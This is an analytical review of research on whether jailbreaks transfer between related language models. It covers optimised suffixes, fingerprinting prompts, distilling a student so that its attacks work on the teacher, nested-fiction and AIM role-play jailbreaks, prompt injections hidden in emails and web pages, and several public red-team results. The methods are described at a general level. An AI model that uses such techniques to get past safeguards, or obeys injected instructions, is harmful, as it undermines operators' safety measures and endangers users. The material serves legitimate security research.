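The Llama 2 and Vicuna results from Biswas and colleagues do not clearly show that shared ancestry helps attacks transfer. Suffixes made on Vicuna broke Llama 2 on 16.5% of requests, nearly as many as suffixes made on Llama 2 itself. On Falcon and MPT, suffixes from either source did less than two-thirds as well as suffixes made on those targets. But by the same measure, transfer to Mistral, which has no known link to either source, was about as successful as transfer between Llama 2 and Vicuna. Biswas and colleagues also give no success rates without a suffix. Mistral may have answered many of these requests anyway, and Llama 2 may have answered some of its 16.5%, though it rarely complies with plain harmful requests. The 16.5% figure also conflicts with Meade and colleagues' near-zero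 result for transfer from Vicuna to Llama 2, but the two studies used different optimisers, requests and judges.

In *Snare* (2026), researchers trained LoRA adapters specifically to defend three chat models against suffix attacks. Each adapted model shared almost all its weights with its base model, but suffixes that broke one had almost no success on the other. This does not contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that attacks survive ordinary adapters, but it shows that an adapter can remove an inherited weakness if its training targets that weakness.

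### Prompts that identify a model's descendants

Some researchers use the same kind of attack to identify models rather than to jailbreak them. A company that releases a model under a licence may want to know whether a competitor's product runs on it, when it can see only the product's answers. Asking the product which model it uses is unreliable, because a model trained on another model's answers may give that model's name as its own. Mixtral's answers, for example, identified it as BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, and OpenChat 3.5's answers identified it as GPT-4. A system message can also instruct a model to give a false name.

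Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, looked instead for prompts that make a model and its descendants give the same odd answer. For each of many common-knowledge questions they chose a wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. They then optimised a meaningless string to go before the question until the original model gave that answer. To test a suspect model $f$, they send it the $N$ prompts $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and count how often it gives the chosen answers $t_1, \dots, t_N$:

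$$\text{TRR}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a_i)\ \text{gives}\ t_i\big].$$

This target response rate has the same form as an attack success rate, but it is much easier to check whether an answer about the sunrise is wrong than whether a response is harmful. A high rate alone does not show descent, because a prompt might mislead any model. Jin and colleagues conclude that the suspect is a descendant only if its rate is well above that of unrelated models.

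The original models in their tests were the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Published fine-tunes of these models gave the chosen answers significantly more often than unrelated models did. This is evidence that models inherit these responses through fine-tuning that other developers did for their own reasons. The researchers had no stake in showing that jailbreaks are dangerous. They did want their method to work, but that meant showing that unrelated models do not give the chosen answers, whereas a team with a new jailbreak would like it to work on every model.

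The prompts also had to be changed to work as a test of ancestry. Ordinary optimised suffixes often contain meaningful fragments, and any model may act on the meaning, whatever its weights. Jin and colleagues therefore built their strings only from pieces of words and excluded words connected with the chosen answer. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues had the same problem with TRAP, a 2024 method that optimises a suffix so that a model asked for a random number always gives one chosen in advance. At first the optimiser put the number in the suffix as digits, Roman numerals or French words, so the researchers had to filter out such strings.

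TRAP tests whether a product runs on one exact model by checking whether it answers a question with a chosen three-digit number. A single question identified the model in over 95% of cases, with false alarms in under 0.2%. An unrelated model picking three-digit numbers at random would match about once in a thousand tries, so the false alarm rate was close to chance. Gubri and colleagues also report that TRAP distinguishes a model from others trained on the same data. This is direct evidence that shared data did not reproduce these particular responses, though TRAP does not involve refusals. The method tolerates minor changes to a model, but a substantially fine-tuned version may no longer give the chosen number, and TRAP was not meant to recognise it.

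RoFL, a later method, aims to find prompts that still work after a model is fine-tuned. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), it starts with a random string, records the original model's response, and then optimises the string until the original and several models derived from it all give that response. Tan and colleagues' PGP attack uses much the same idea. The two groups had different aims, but both found that optimising a prompt on some of a parent model's descendants can make it work on untested ones.

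### How easily the response disappears

A descendant can stop giving the chosen answer for reasons largely unrelated to its weights, such as a different chat template. A template is the fixed layout in which a chat model receives a user's message, with markers for each speaker and often a system message, and fine-tunes of one parent may use different templates. Jin and colleagues found that prompts optimised under one template were less effective on derived models that used another, so they optimised each prompt under several templates at once.

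Even an unmodified model can change its answer when the system message changes. Gubri and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B-Chat for a random four-digit number. It always gave 4529 under its default system message, 8273 under a message for marketing work and 2341 under one about Shakespeare. The prompts included none of TRAP's suffixes, but the results show that a general instruction can alter a response that looks fixed. A company that builds a product on a parent model will usually write its own system message.

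Small changes to the prompt can also remove the effect. *EverTracer* (2025) tested prompts after randomly deleting 5% or 10% of their characters. ProFLingo's prompts were particularly fragile, and even slight deletions could stop them working. The paper proposes a rival method, but the result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak suffix depends on the exact order of its tokens.

An operator can also block such prompts before they reach the model. A filter can use a small language model to measure how improbable a prompt is and reject those that are too improbable. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* reports that a filter built on Llama-3.2-1B stopped all of RoFL's prompts with no loss of quality on ordinary requests. Even the older GPT-2 stopped about 90% of the prompts made for Qwen-2.5-7B, with little loss of quality. So if a suspect product does not give the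 chosen answer, its operator may have filtered the prompt, and the product may still be a descendant with all its parent's weaknesses. The same applies to a failed gibberish jailbreak.

If the margin argument is right, merging should affect transfer less than heavy fine-tuning does. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same parent, shifting its weights by $d_1$ and $d_2$, and a third averages the results. The merged model's weights have shifted by $(d_1+d_2)/2$, so its margin on an inherited prompt should change by about the average of the margin changes in the two fine-tuned models. If one fine-tune cuts the margin by 1 and the other by 3, the merge should cut it by about 2. A prompt that works on both fine-tuned models would then probably work on the merged model too. This prediction relies on the linear approximation, which could fail for large shifts.

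### Other things that relatives share

An attack might work better on a related model because the two models share a tokenizer, as well as because they share weights. Another developer's model may split a suffix into different tokens, which could stop it from working. But a shared tokenizer is neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer. Suffixes failed to transfer between the Llama 2 chat models, which share a tokenizer, and Vicuna's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

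GCG can add up gradients from several models only if they share a tokenizer vocabulary, so Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2. Many multi-model suffixes therefore come from Vicuna, Guanaco and other models built on Llama, which may make Llama's descendants look unusually vulnerable to transferred attacks.

Templates can hide inheritance, as they did for Jin and colleagues, or make transfer look inherited when it is not. Meade and colleagues gave Vicuna and Guanaco the same template and system message, which may have helped suffixes pass from one to the other. The shared template cannot explain all of the transfer, because Vicuna's suffixes also worked on Koala and MPT, which had different templates.

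Weak safety training is the most serious confound, because popular fine-tunes often have less of it than their parents. Subtracting the success rate without a suffix does not fully correct for this. Meade and colleagues' models trained only on example dialogues refused most plain harmful requests, but suffixes from several sources worked on many of them.

The same difficulty is greater with small models. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, attacked three large chat models and tried the prompts on six small ones, some with only about 130 million parameters. In one of their examples of transfer, the small model answered a prompt about automating hate speech with a rambling reply about a bot that would try to kill it, which they present as an unsafe response. Such a model may be rambling rather than giving way to the attack,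 so a harmful-looking answer from it is weak evidence that it shares a weakness with the large model.

A fair comparison would use related and unrelated targets with the same tokenizer, template and strength of refusal. The closest so far is Tan and colleagues' comparison of fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B with fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B, which share a tokenizer and a developer's safety training. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B worked on 40.2% of requests to the 7B fine-tunes and 0.6% of requests to the 13B fine-tunes. The 13B fine-tunes are also harder to break when GCG is run directly on them, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in transfer.

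## Experiments on models that share training data but not weights

The two Llama 2 chat models share a developer and much of their training data, but adversarial suffixes that work on the 7B model seldom work on the 13B model. Distillation ties two models more closely, because the student trains directly on the teacher's outputs. Zou and colleagues suspected that distillation explained why Vicuna's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5, and they proposed distilling other closed models to test this. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025, revised for ICLR 2026), Angell and colleagues surveyed jailbreaks across many models, then ran a similar test with open models as teachers.

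### Measuring how alike two models are

The survey covers 20 open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The team applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which gave 10,329 prompts. They did not optimise these prompts on any of the 20 models. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers by the StrongREJECT criteria. In the survey, a prompt "transfers" if it breaks both models in a pair, and either model can be treated as the source.

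To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca data set. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each instruction, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction they then listed the 100 others whose activations lay closest. Two models count as similar if their lists agree. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of links from each instruction to its nearest neighbours in the two models, the similarity is the number of links they share divided by the number of different links in total:

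$$m = \frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

Suppose each of four instructions (write a poem, write a song, explain a tax, plan a budget) is linked to its nearest neighbour. In model A, the poem and the song are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the tax and the budget. Model B has the same links, except that the budget's nearest neighbour is the song. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

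A score of 0.28 means that two models share about 44 of every 100 neighbours on average, and a score of 0.5 means they share about 67. If neighbours were picked at random from 10,000 instructions, the models would share one. The measure uses only the lists of neighbours, so it can compare models with different widths or tokenizers, and rotating one model's activations does not change the score.

Neighbour lists separate models better than the centred kernel alignment that Gupta and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5.

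The survey uses the network depth, out of several tried, at which similarity best predicted transfer. This probably makes the relationship between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it would on a new set of models.

### Predicting which prompts will work

For each pair, the researchers measured how well a prompt's strength on the source (its average score there) predicts its success on the target (a best score of at least 0.5). They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one.

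The AUROC is not a transfer rate, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose five prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on the source, and only those with strengths 0.9 and 0.4 break the target. If we pair each of the two successes with each of the three failures, the success is stronger on the source in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If we add 95 prompts that do nothing to either model, the AUROC rises to 0.99, while the target's attack success rate falls from 40% to 2%. As before, one of the two prompts with a strength of at least 0.5 on the source breaks the target.

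Many of the 10,329 prompts probably failed on both models, since Angell (2026) said in a talk about the work that success rates were fairly low. Prompts that fail on both models therefore contribute to the AUROC, as do prompts that succeed on both. The team averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer for each pair so that neither direction would dominate.

No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones, so similarity was sufficient for good prediction in this sample but not necessary. Angell called the overall correlation loose but found it much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and interpreted this as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Six models make 15 pairs, and each model appears in five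 of them, so the tighter trend is much less certain than the number of points on a plot suggests.

The scoring also adds noise. In nearly one case in five, a single prompt drew both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten answers. Only the best of the target's ten answers counts, so a prompt that rarely works can be scored as a success. Angell now thinks ten answers are far too few to measure rare failures.

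The larger difficulty is that the survey does not separate the effects of shared data, shared weights and similar safety training. Models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, and they tended to be vulnerable to the same prompts. Angell expected them to be more similar because they often train on the same data or on each other's outputs, but some may also share weights. For example, the sample includes Gemma and Gemma 1.1 at both 2 and 7 billion parameters, and three generations of Llama at 70 billion.

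Measuring similarity on harmless prompts could also miss differences in refusal. A listener at the talk pointed out that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model after it would represent ordinary prompts almost identically but refuse very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker test of similarity, so it is more striking that they predict anything about jailbreaks, but he accepted that someone could construct a counterexample. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat come close to being one, since they share a base model, yet suffixes made on Vicuna-7B barely worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat in Meade and colleagues' tests.

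### Personas and ciphers

Among the 33 strategies, persona prompts, which ask the model to play a character or to help someone with a respectable reason for asking, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request by encoding it or removing letters. Angell and colleagues attribute this to persona prompts using ordinary language, which all the models represent in broadly similar ways, while a cipher depends on quirks of one model.

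A simpler reason may account for part of the difference. A model has to decode a cipher before it can help, and some models can't. In an example from Angell, a model given a request with its vowels removed did not refuse, but it misunderstood and explained how to log in to another computer in the normal way. The StrongREJECT judge scores such an answer as a failed attack. Ciphers may therefore transfer badly partly because one model of a pair can't decode them, which could happen even if the two models' refusals had identical gaps.

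Persona prompts fit the idea of shared representations better. Ball and colleagues cite work showing that jailbreaks often make a harmful request look more like a harmless one in the model's activations. If two models represent harmless requests in much the same way, a jailbreak that makes a harmful request resemble them in one model should often do so in the other. That would explain why similarity on harmless prompts, which trigger no refusals, helps predict whether jailbreaks transfer.

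Only two of the survey's 33 strategies add optimised suffixes, both using ready-made GCG suffixes that other researchers had selected because they transferred. The survey is therefore mostly evidence about prompts that people or language models wrote. Angell doubted that one mechanism explains all transfer. He thought that a gibberish suffix might interfere with the refusal direction, because a model packs many features into the same activations and the features disturb one another, but he did not think this necessarily explained why persona prompts transfer.

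### Training one model on another's answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues tried to make models more similar. They trained three students, each on the answers of a teacher from another family: Qwen-2.5 7B on Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B on Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B on Gemma-2 27B. They then tested attacks developed on each student against its teacher.

Each student made one pass through the teacher's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. The team never sent the teacher a harmful request during this step. They did add 5,120 refusals that the student itself had written, ten for each of 512 harmful requests, because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone would have damaged its safety training. When they left the refusals out, according to Angell, the student stopped refusing altogether. (In the talk he put the data at roughly 5,000 answers and 500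 refusals, a tenth of the paper's figures. The ratio is the same.)

The similarity between Qwen-2.5 14B and its Gemma teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Most of the rise came early in training, and similarity then levelled off.

These gains probably overstate how far the models converged in general. The 52,000 training instructions and the 10,000 used to measure similarity both came from Alpaca, so the student had apparently trained on the instructions later used to test it. Measuring similarity on a separate set of harmless prompts would show how much of the gain extends beyond the training instructions.

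The researchers then measured transfer by averaging the teacher's best score on each prompt that was strong on the student, using several cut-offs for "strong" from 0.5 to 0.9. On the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, transfer rose during training for all three pairs at every cut-off. The gains were slight for the two smaller pairs and larger for Qwen-2.5 14B and Gemma.

Distillation raised the transfer rate by changing which prompts were strong on the student. The teacher and the prompts stayed the same, so the same prompts broke the teacher before and after. Suppose 200 prompts are strong on the original student and 80 of them also break the teacher, a rate of 40%. After distillation, the student resists 60 of the prompts that the teacher already resisted. That leaves 140 strong prompts, of which 80 break the teacher, so the rate rises to 57%. The student is now a better predictor of what will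 work on the teacher, which helps an attacker who wants to send the teacher as few suspicious requests as possible.

The test with newly made suffixes goes further, because a suffix made on the distilled student differs from one made on the original. The team ran a version of GCG on each student before and after distillation, using the 313 requests. Suffixes made after distillation transferred better to the teacher for all three pairs and at every cut-off. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest pair, close to 50% for the next and larger for the biggest.

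This is the study's best evidence that imitation helps an attacker find prompts that work on the teacher. However, part of the gain may still come from better selection, because the score again counts only suffixes that were strong on the student. The team also used the best saved copy of each student, which inflates the result if "best" meant best at transfer. They tested only one kind of optimised attack and one training set-up.

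The evidence for the apparent effect of size comes from three pairs that also differ in family, so the effect could easily have another cause. Angell suspected that the student's size mattered more than the teacher's. The team always chose a student smaller than its teacher, reasoning that anyone copying a leading closed model would have to do the same.

### What caused the increase

Angell and colleagues also distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one, but the similarity between the two hardly changed. They suggest that a small model can match a larger one only to a limited extent, and that these two were probably close to that limit already, because developers often train small models on the same data as larger models in the same family or distil them from those models.

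The control rules out the simple explanation that any student becomes more like any teacher after training on Alpaca. It is less useful for explaining transfer because it measures only similarity. If transfer also stayed flat for the Llama pair, the result would support the claim that similarity drives transfer, but if transfer rose, something else in the training would have to be responsible.

A more direct control would train the same student on a different teacher's answers and then test its attacks on the original target. If Qwen-2.5 7B produced equally good attacks on Llama-3.1 8B after imitating Gemma, imitating Llama in particular would not be the cause. A questioner at the talk asked about this possibility for another result, wondering whether the effect came from the teacher or whether any similar amount of fine-tuning would produce it. Angell said he did not have enough evidence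 to say which.

AIM is a well-known role-play prompt in which the model speaks as an amoral character in a story. It scored nearly 0.9 on average on Qwen-2.5 7B, while Llama-3.1 8B mostly refused. After Qwen had trained on Llama's harmless answers, it refused most of the AIM prompts too. Qwen may have learned this resistance from Llama, even though the jailbreak never appeared in the training data. But the team had also mixed in 5,120 examples of refusals, which could have made Qwen more cautious about AIM whoever its teacher was. Angell had picked AIM because it showed the largest gap between models, and he presented the result as an interesting example, not a general conclusion.

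AIM also illustrates the selection effect. The benchmark contains 313 AIM prompts, one for each request, and most were presumably strong on Qwen before training. Once Qwen refused them, they dropped out of the calculation, and the transfer score to Llama rose because Llama had refused them from the start.

Angell also drew a comparison with subliminal learning, in which a model told to prefer owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, but did not see it when the two models came from different base models. Angell's pairs came from different families, so the transfer between them needs a different explanation. A likely difference is that answers to 52,000 instructions, unlike lists of numbers, contain a great deal of ordinary information about how the teacher interprets requests.

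Distillation changes both what a student represents and how it behaves, so the two are also hard to separate. Gupta and colleagues argue that text attacks can transfer even if two models' activations do not match. If so, a student trained to answer like its teacher could share the teacher's weaknesses because the two respond alike, with similar activations as a by-product. Angell acknowledged in the talk that similarity may be a proxy for something else.

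A model's behaviour alone gives some indication of how susceptible it is to jailbreaks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* compares 79 models from 24 providers, and 100 configurations of a single base model, and uses models already tested for jailbreaks to predict how susceptible others will be. Similar susceptibility doesn't imply that attacks transfer, because two models could be equally easy to break with entirely different prompts.

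*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* states in its abstract on the conference's website that raising similarity through distillation "causally" increases transfer. The published proceedings use "systematically" instead, which suits the evidence better. In all three pairs, the student became a better stand-in for its teacher without receiving any of the teacher's weights, but the intervention does not isolate similarity as the reason.

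### Imitating a model and training on similar data

Distillation passes on more than general knowledge of a task, as research on classifiers had indicated years earlier. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Nils Lukas and colleagues, deals with a company that suspects a competitor of copying its classifier. The competitor could have trained a surrogate, which imitates the original, or what the paper calls a reference model, which is trained independently for the same task. Both may be equally accurate, so the company cannot tell them apart by accuracy.

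Lukas and colleagues hypothesised that some adversarial examples are "conferrable", meaning that the original model and its surrogates give the same wrong answer to them while reference models give a different one. To test whether a suspect model is a copy, the researchers generate conferrable examples on the original and check whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers. Ordinary transferable examples would not work because they would also mislead the reference models, which are not copies. A competitor could retrain the copy to resist adversarial examples, and the researchers expected that anticipating this defence when generating the examples would make the test harder to evade.

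The idea follows the same logic as ProFLingo's prompts for identifying a language model's descendants, except that a surrogate can inherit the mistake without the original's weights. The evidence is also limited in the same way. Because the method looks for examples that separate imitations from independent models, it can show that such examples exist but not that a typical attack behaves like one.

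This distinction helps reconcile Angell and colleagues' results with the failures between the Llama 2 chat models. Two models trained on similar web text learn about the same world but may still respond differently to an unusual prompt. A distilled student learns from tens of thousands of the teacher's responses, including its wording and how it interprets ambiguous requests. TRAP's results fit this explanation, since its suffixes distinguished a model from others trained on the same data.

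Shared data could still matter for persona prompts. Models trained on similar text should interpret a role-play in similar ways, and persona prompts transferred most widely in the survey. The transfer failures between the Llama 2 models all involved optimised suffixes, which depend much more on one model's weights. A direct comparison would train two models separately on the same data and a third on the outputs of one of them, give all three the same safety training, and test both kinds of attack on each. Angell and colleagues compared each student only with its own earlier version, so they could not measure how much imitation adds to the effect of shared data.

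Their experiments also test transfer in only one direction, from student to teacher. An attacker who distils a product wants attacks made on the student to work on the teacher. A company that trains a model on another company's answers has the opposite worry, that attacks known to work on the teacher will also work on its own model. Transfer in that direction could be stronger or weaker, because a student may refuse more or less readily than its teacher. The AIM result is the closest the team came to testing this, and there the student, if anything, inherited a strength.

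All three teachers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published controlled test with a closed model as the teacher, although that is the case Zou and colleagues had in mind and the one an attacker would care about most. Such a test would also have to account for any filters in front of the closed model.

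## Evidence from deployed AI products

A company that sells an AI product adds a system message to the model, and often filters that check requests and answers. It need not disclose which earlier model it started from. Tests of products therefore give some idea of how widely an attack works in practice, but they usually don't show whether it transferred because the products share base weights or training data.

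### A public notice about eight chatbots

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, which notifies companies of security flaws that researchers report, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note on two jailbreaks that affect several companies' products. Both use ordinary language. In the first, the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the chatbot's safety rules do not apply. In the second, the user asks the chatbot how it should not answer a request, then switches back and forth between ordinary and forbidden questions.

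The table shows which products the centre listed as affected, when it notified each company, and whether the company replied.

| Product | First jailbreak | Second jailbreak | Company notified (2025) | Statement from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | yes | yes | 6 March | none |
| Claude (Anthropic) | yes | yes | 6 March | none |
| Gemini (Google) | yes | yes | 6 March | none |
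| Mistral AI | yes | yes | 6 March | none |
| DeepSeek | yes | yes | 6 March | 27 March |
| Meta AI | yes | not listed | 18 March | none |
| Grok (X) | yes | yes | 8 April | none |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | yes | yes | no entry | no entry |

DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" its chatbot had apparently revealed were hallucinations. The centre's record lists DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although the note includes it among the affected products. According to the note, various vendors replied and changed their services, but DeepSeek's is the only reply on record, and in it the company promises only to keep improving the model's protection in general.

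The centre concluded that the two jailbreaks point to a systemic weakness, because nearly the same wording worked on so many products. It rated them low in severity on their own but thought their reach raised the risk. The note gives no success rates, numbers of attempts or model versions, so readers can't tell whether the jailbreaks worked on a given product every time or only rarely.

ChatGPT and Copilot are the only pair on the list whose models are likely to be related, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. This could explain why the same jailbreaks worked on both, but they also worked on Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are not known to share a base model with ChatGPT. Copilot might therefore have been vulnerable whatever model it used. Both jailbreaks resemble the persona prompts that transferred more widely than ciphers in Angell and colleagues' survey.

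Public notices also give an incomplete picture of how many products a jailbreak affects. In January 2025 the centre had published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, about a jailbreak that relies on questions about a particular period of history, but a notice about one product is not evidence that others resist the same attack. Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers who find a flaw often tell one developer and leave out others whose systems have it too. They propose a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company concerned. Researchers may have trouble telling every company themselves because, according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

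### An attack competition with 22 models

Competitions produce far more data than notices do, under more uniform conditions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models from eight developers. The organisers set the models up as agents in 44 simulated jobs, with tools such as databases and shopping sites. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

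An attempt succeeded if the agent broke the rules of its job, for example if a medical clerk's assistant disclosed another patient's records. This differs from the usual jailbreak because many of the rules came from the agent's instructions, not from safety training. The attacks were prompt injections, which are inputs that make an agent ignore its instructions. Some came directly from the user, and others were hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or an email. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. The success rate per session was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden ones.

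After the contest, the organisers tried attacks that had worked on one model on each of the others. Attacks often transferred between models from the same developer, and the organisers cite two pairs, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. They infer that related models share weaknesses. GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger than GPT-4o, so neither can be a plain fine-tune of the other. If these two share weaknesses, the likely causes are similar training data, similar safety training or distillation. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its two models share weights, so inherited weights could also explain transfer between them.

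Differences in robustness between models complicate the comparison. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models tended to work widely, while less robust models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks found on many other models. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is hard to attack, an attack that succeeds against it might also succeed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet even if the two models had nothing in common. Isolating the effect of a shared developer would require comparing that attack with an equally strong one found on another company's model.

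One contest participant wrote an attack template with a gap for any harmful task. It made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro break the rules in 58%, 50% and 45% of the jobs tested, compared with 33% for both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The higher rates for the Google models would fit a shared weakness, but those models may simply be easier to break. The organisers picked this template as an example of an attack with unusually wide reach. Most attacks in the contest were closely tailored to one job and one model.

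They then selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of job and model, and ran them on 19 models. One attempt broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all jobs for most models. These rates overstate transfer because up to five of the roughly 107 attacks per job came from the model under test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were not in the contest, so none of the attacks came from them, and the attacks still worked on both. However, both models had older relatives in the contest, and the results do not show whether attacks from those relatives worked better than the rest.

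Gray Swan has since run many more contests, and by late 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 19 of them, with 8.5 million conversations. The tracker used the attacks to test each new model. It measures how well each model resists attack, not how well attacks transfer between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* includes some of the results for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves need to know that it has reasonable safety training by default. This matters for derived models because a company that adds no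 safety training relies on the parent model's.

### Poems that worked on unrelated models

Some attacks need no source model. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent them to 25 closed and open models. Handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. Requests converted to verse with a standard prompt succeeded about 43% of the time, well above the rate for the same kind of request in prose. Success rates varied by developer and exceeded 90% on some developers' models.

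Bisconti and colleagues chose the handwritten poems carefully, so 43% is a safer estimate of the effect of verse alone. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) describes the study as a preprint that had not yet passed peer review. It connects the result with an earlier idea that safety training does not generalise well to styles unlike the plain prose of ordinary instructions. If that is right, unrelated models could share the weakness because their developers all trained them to refuse requests written in prose, even if the models have no common parent and were not trained on each other's answers.

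High success rates also make it hard to tell from the poems whether two models are related. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 62 of the same 100 poems. At least 24 poems must work on both (62 + 62 − 100), and about 38 would if the models' failures were independent. An overlap of 40 between two related models with the same success rate would therefore be weak evidence of an inherited weakness. If each model answered 90 of the poems, the overlap would be at least 80.

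Attacks written as poems already have a high success rate across models, so shared ancestry can raise it only a little. Ancestry could matter more for the models that best resist these attacks, if their fine-tuned descendants resist them too. Testing this would require sending the same poems to parent models and their descendants and comparing the results poem by poem.

### Wide differences in resistance

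In May 2026, Cisco, which sells AI security tools, published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation, where the attacker can rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and conversations between 7.9% and 88.3% (SiliconANGLE, *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe*, 2026). The models' ranking also differed between the two methods.

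Models from one developer often behaved alike. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded against the Claude models 11% to 16% of the time. All three of Amazon's Nova models, unlike most others tested, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones. But the widest gap between closely related models was between two settings of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which multi-turn attacks broke 88% of the time without its reasoning mode and about half as often with it. Two products built on the same model could therefore differ greatly in how easily they are broken, depending on one setting.

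Conley and Chang did not measure transfer. In a conversation, the attacker reacts to each answer, so there is no fixed prompt to try on a second model. Resistance to attack can vary tenfold within one group of leading models, which matters when interpreting other studies.

Cisco had earlier tested eight open-weight models with similar attacks. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* lists models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and others, with attack success rates from about 26% for a small Google Gemma model to more than 90%. Companies can build products on any of these models, so the choice of parent model may greatly affect how well a product resists attacks at the start. But Cisco tested the models, not products built on them, so the results do not show how much of that difference remains after further training, a new system message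 or an added filter.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found a similar spread with publicly known techniques. In July 2026 it automatically combined more than 60 of them and tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations on each of four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), 448 of these attacks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. None did so on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that finding one such attack would cost about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for the other two.

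These attacks are universal, but FAR.AI's release does not report how many worked on both Grok and Gemini, which would be the evidence of transfer. It does show that public techniques succeed against some products and fail against others, so a company can defend against them whatever its model's history. FAR.AI draws a different practical lesson, that an attacker refused by one product can try another. This does not require any jailbreak to transfer.

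### Products whose ancestry is unknown

The most direct evidence of inheritance would come from products built on a known open model. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 tried many jailbreaks on web-based generative AI products. Attacks over several messages were generally better than single messages at getting the products to break safety rules. A repeated-token attack that makes a model leak its training data still worked on one product but not on most others.

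The researchers withheld the products' names to avoid giving a false impression of particular companies. This was reasonable, but it prevents readers from finding out which products share a parent model. Even if the same prompts worked against two of the products, the reason could be a shared parent model, a weakness common to chat models or poor safeguards in both.

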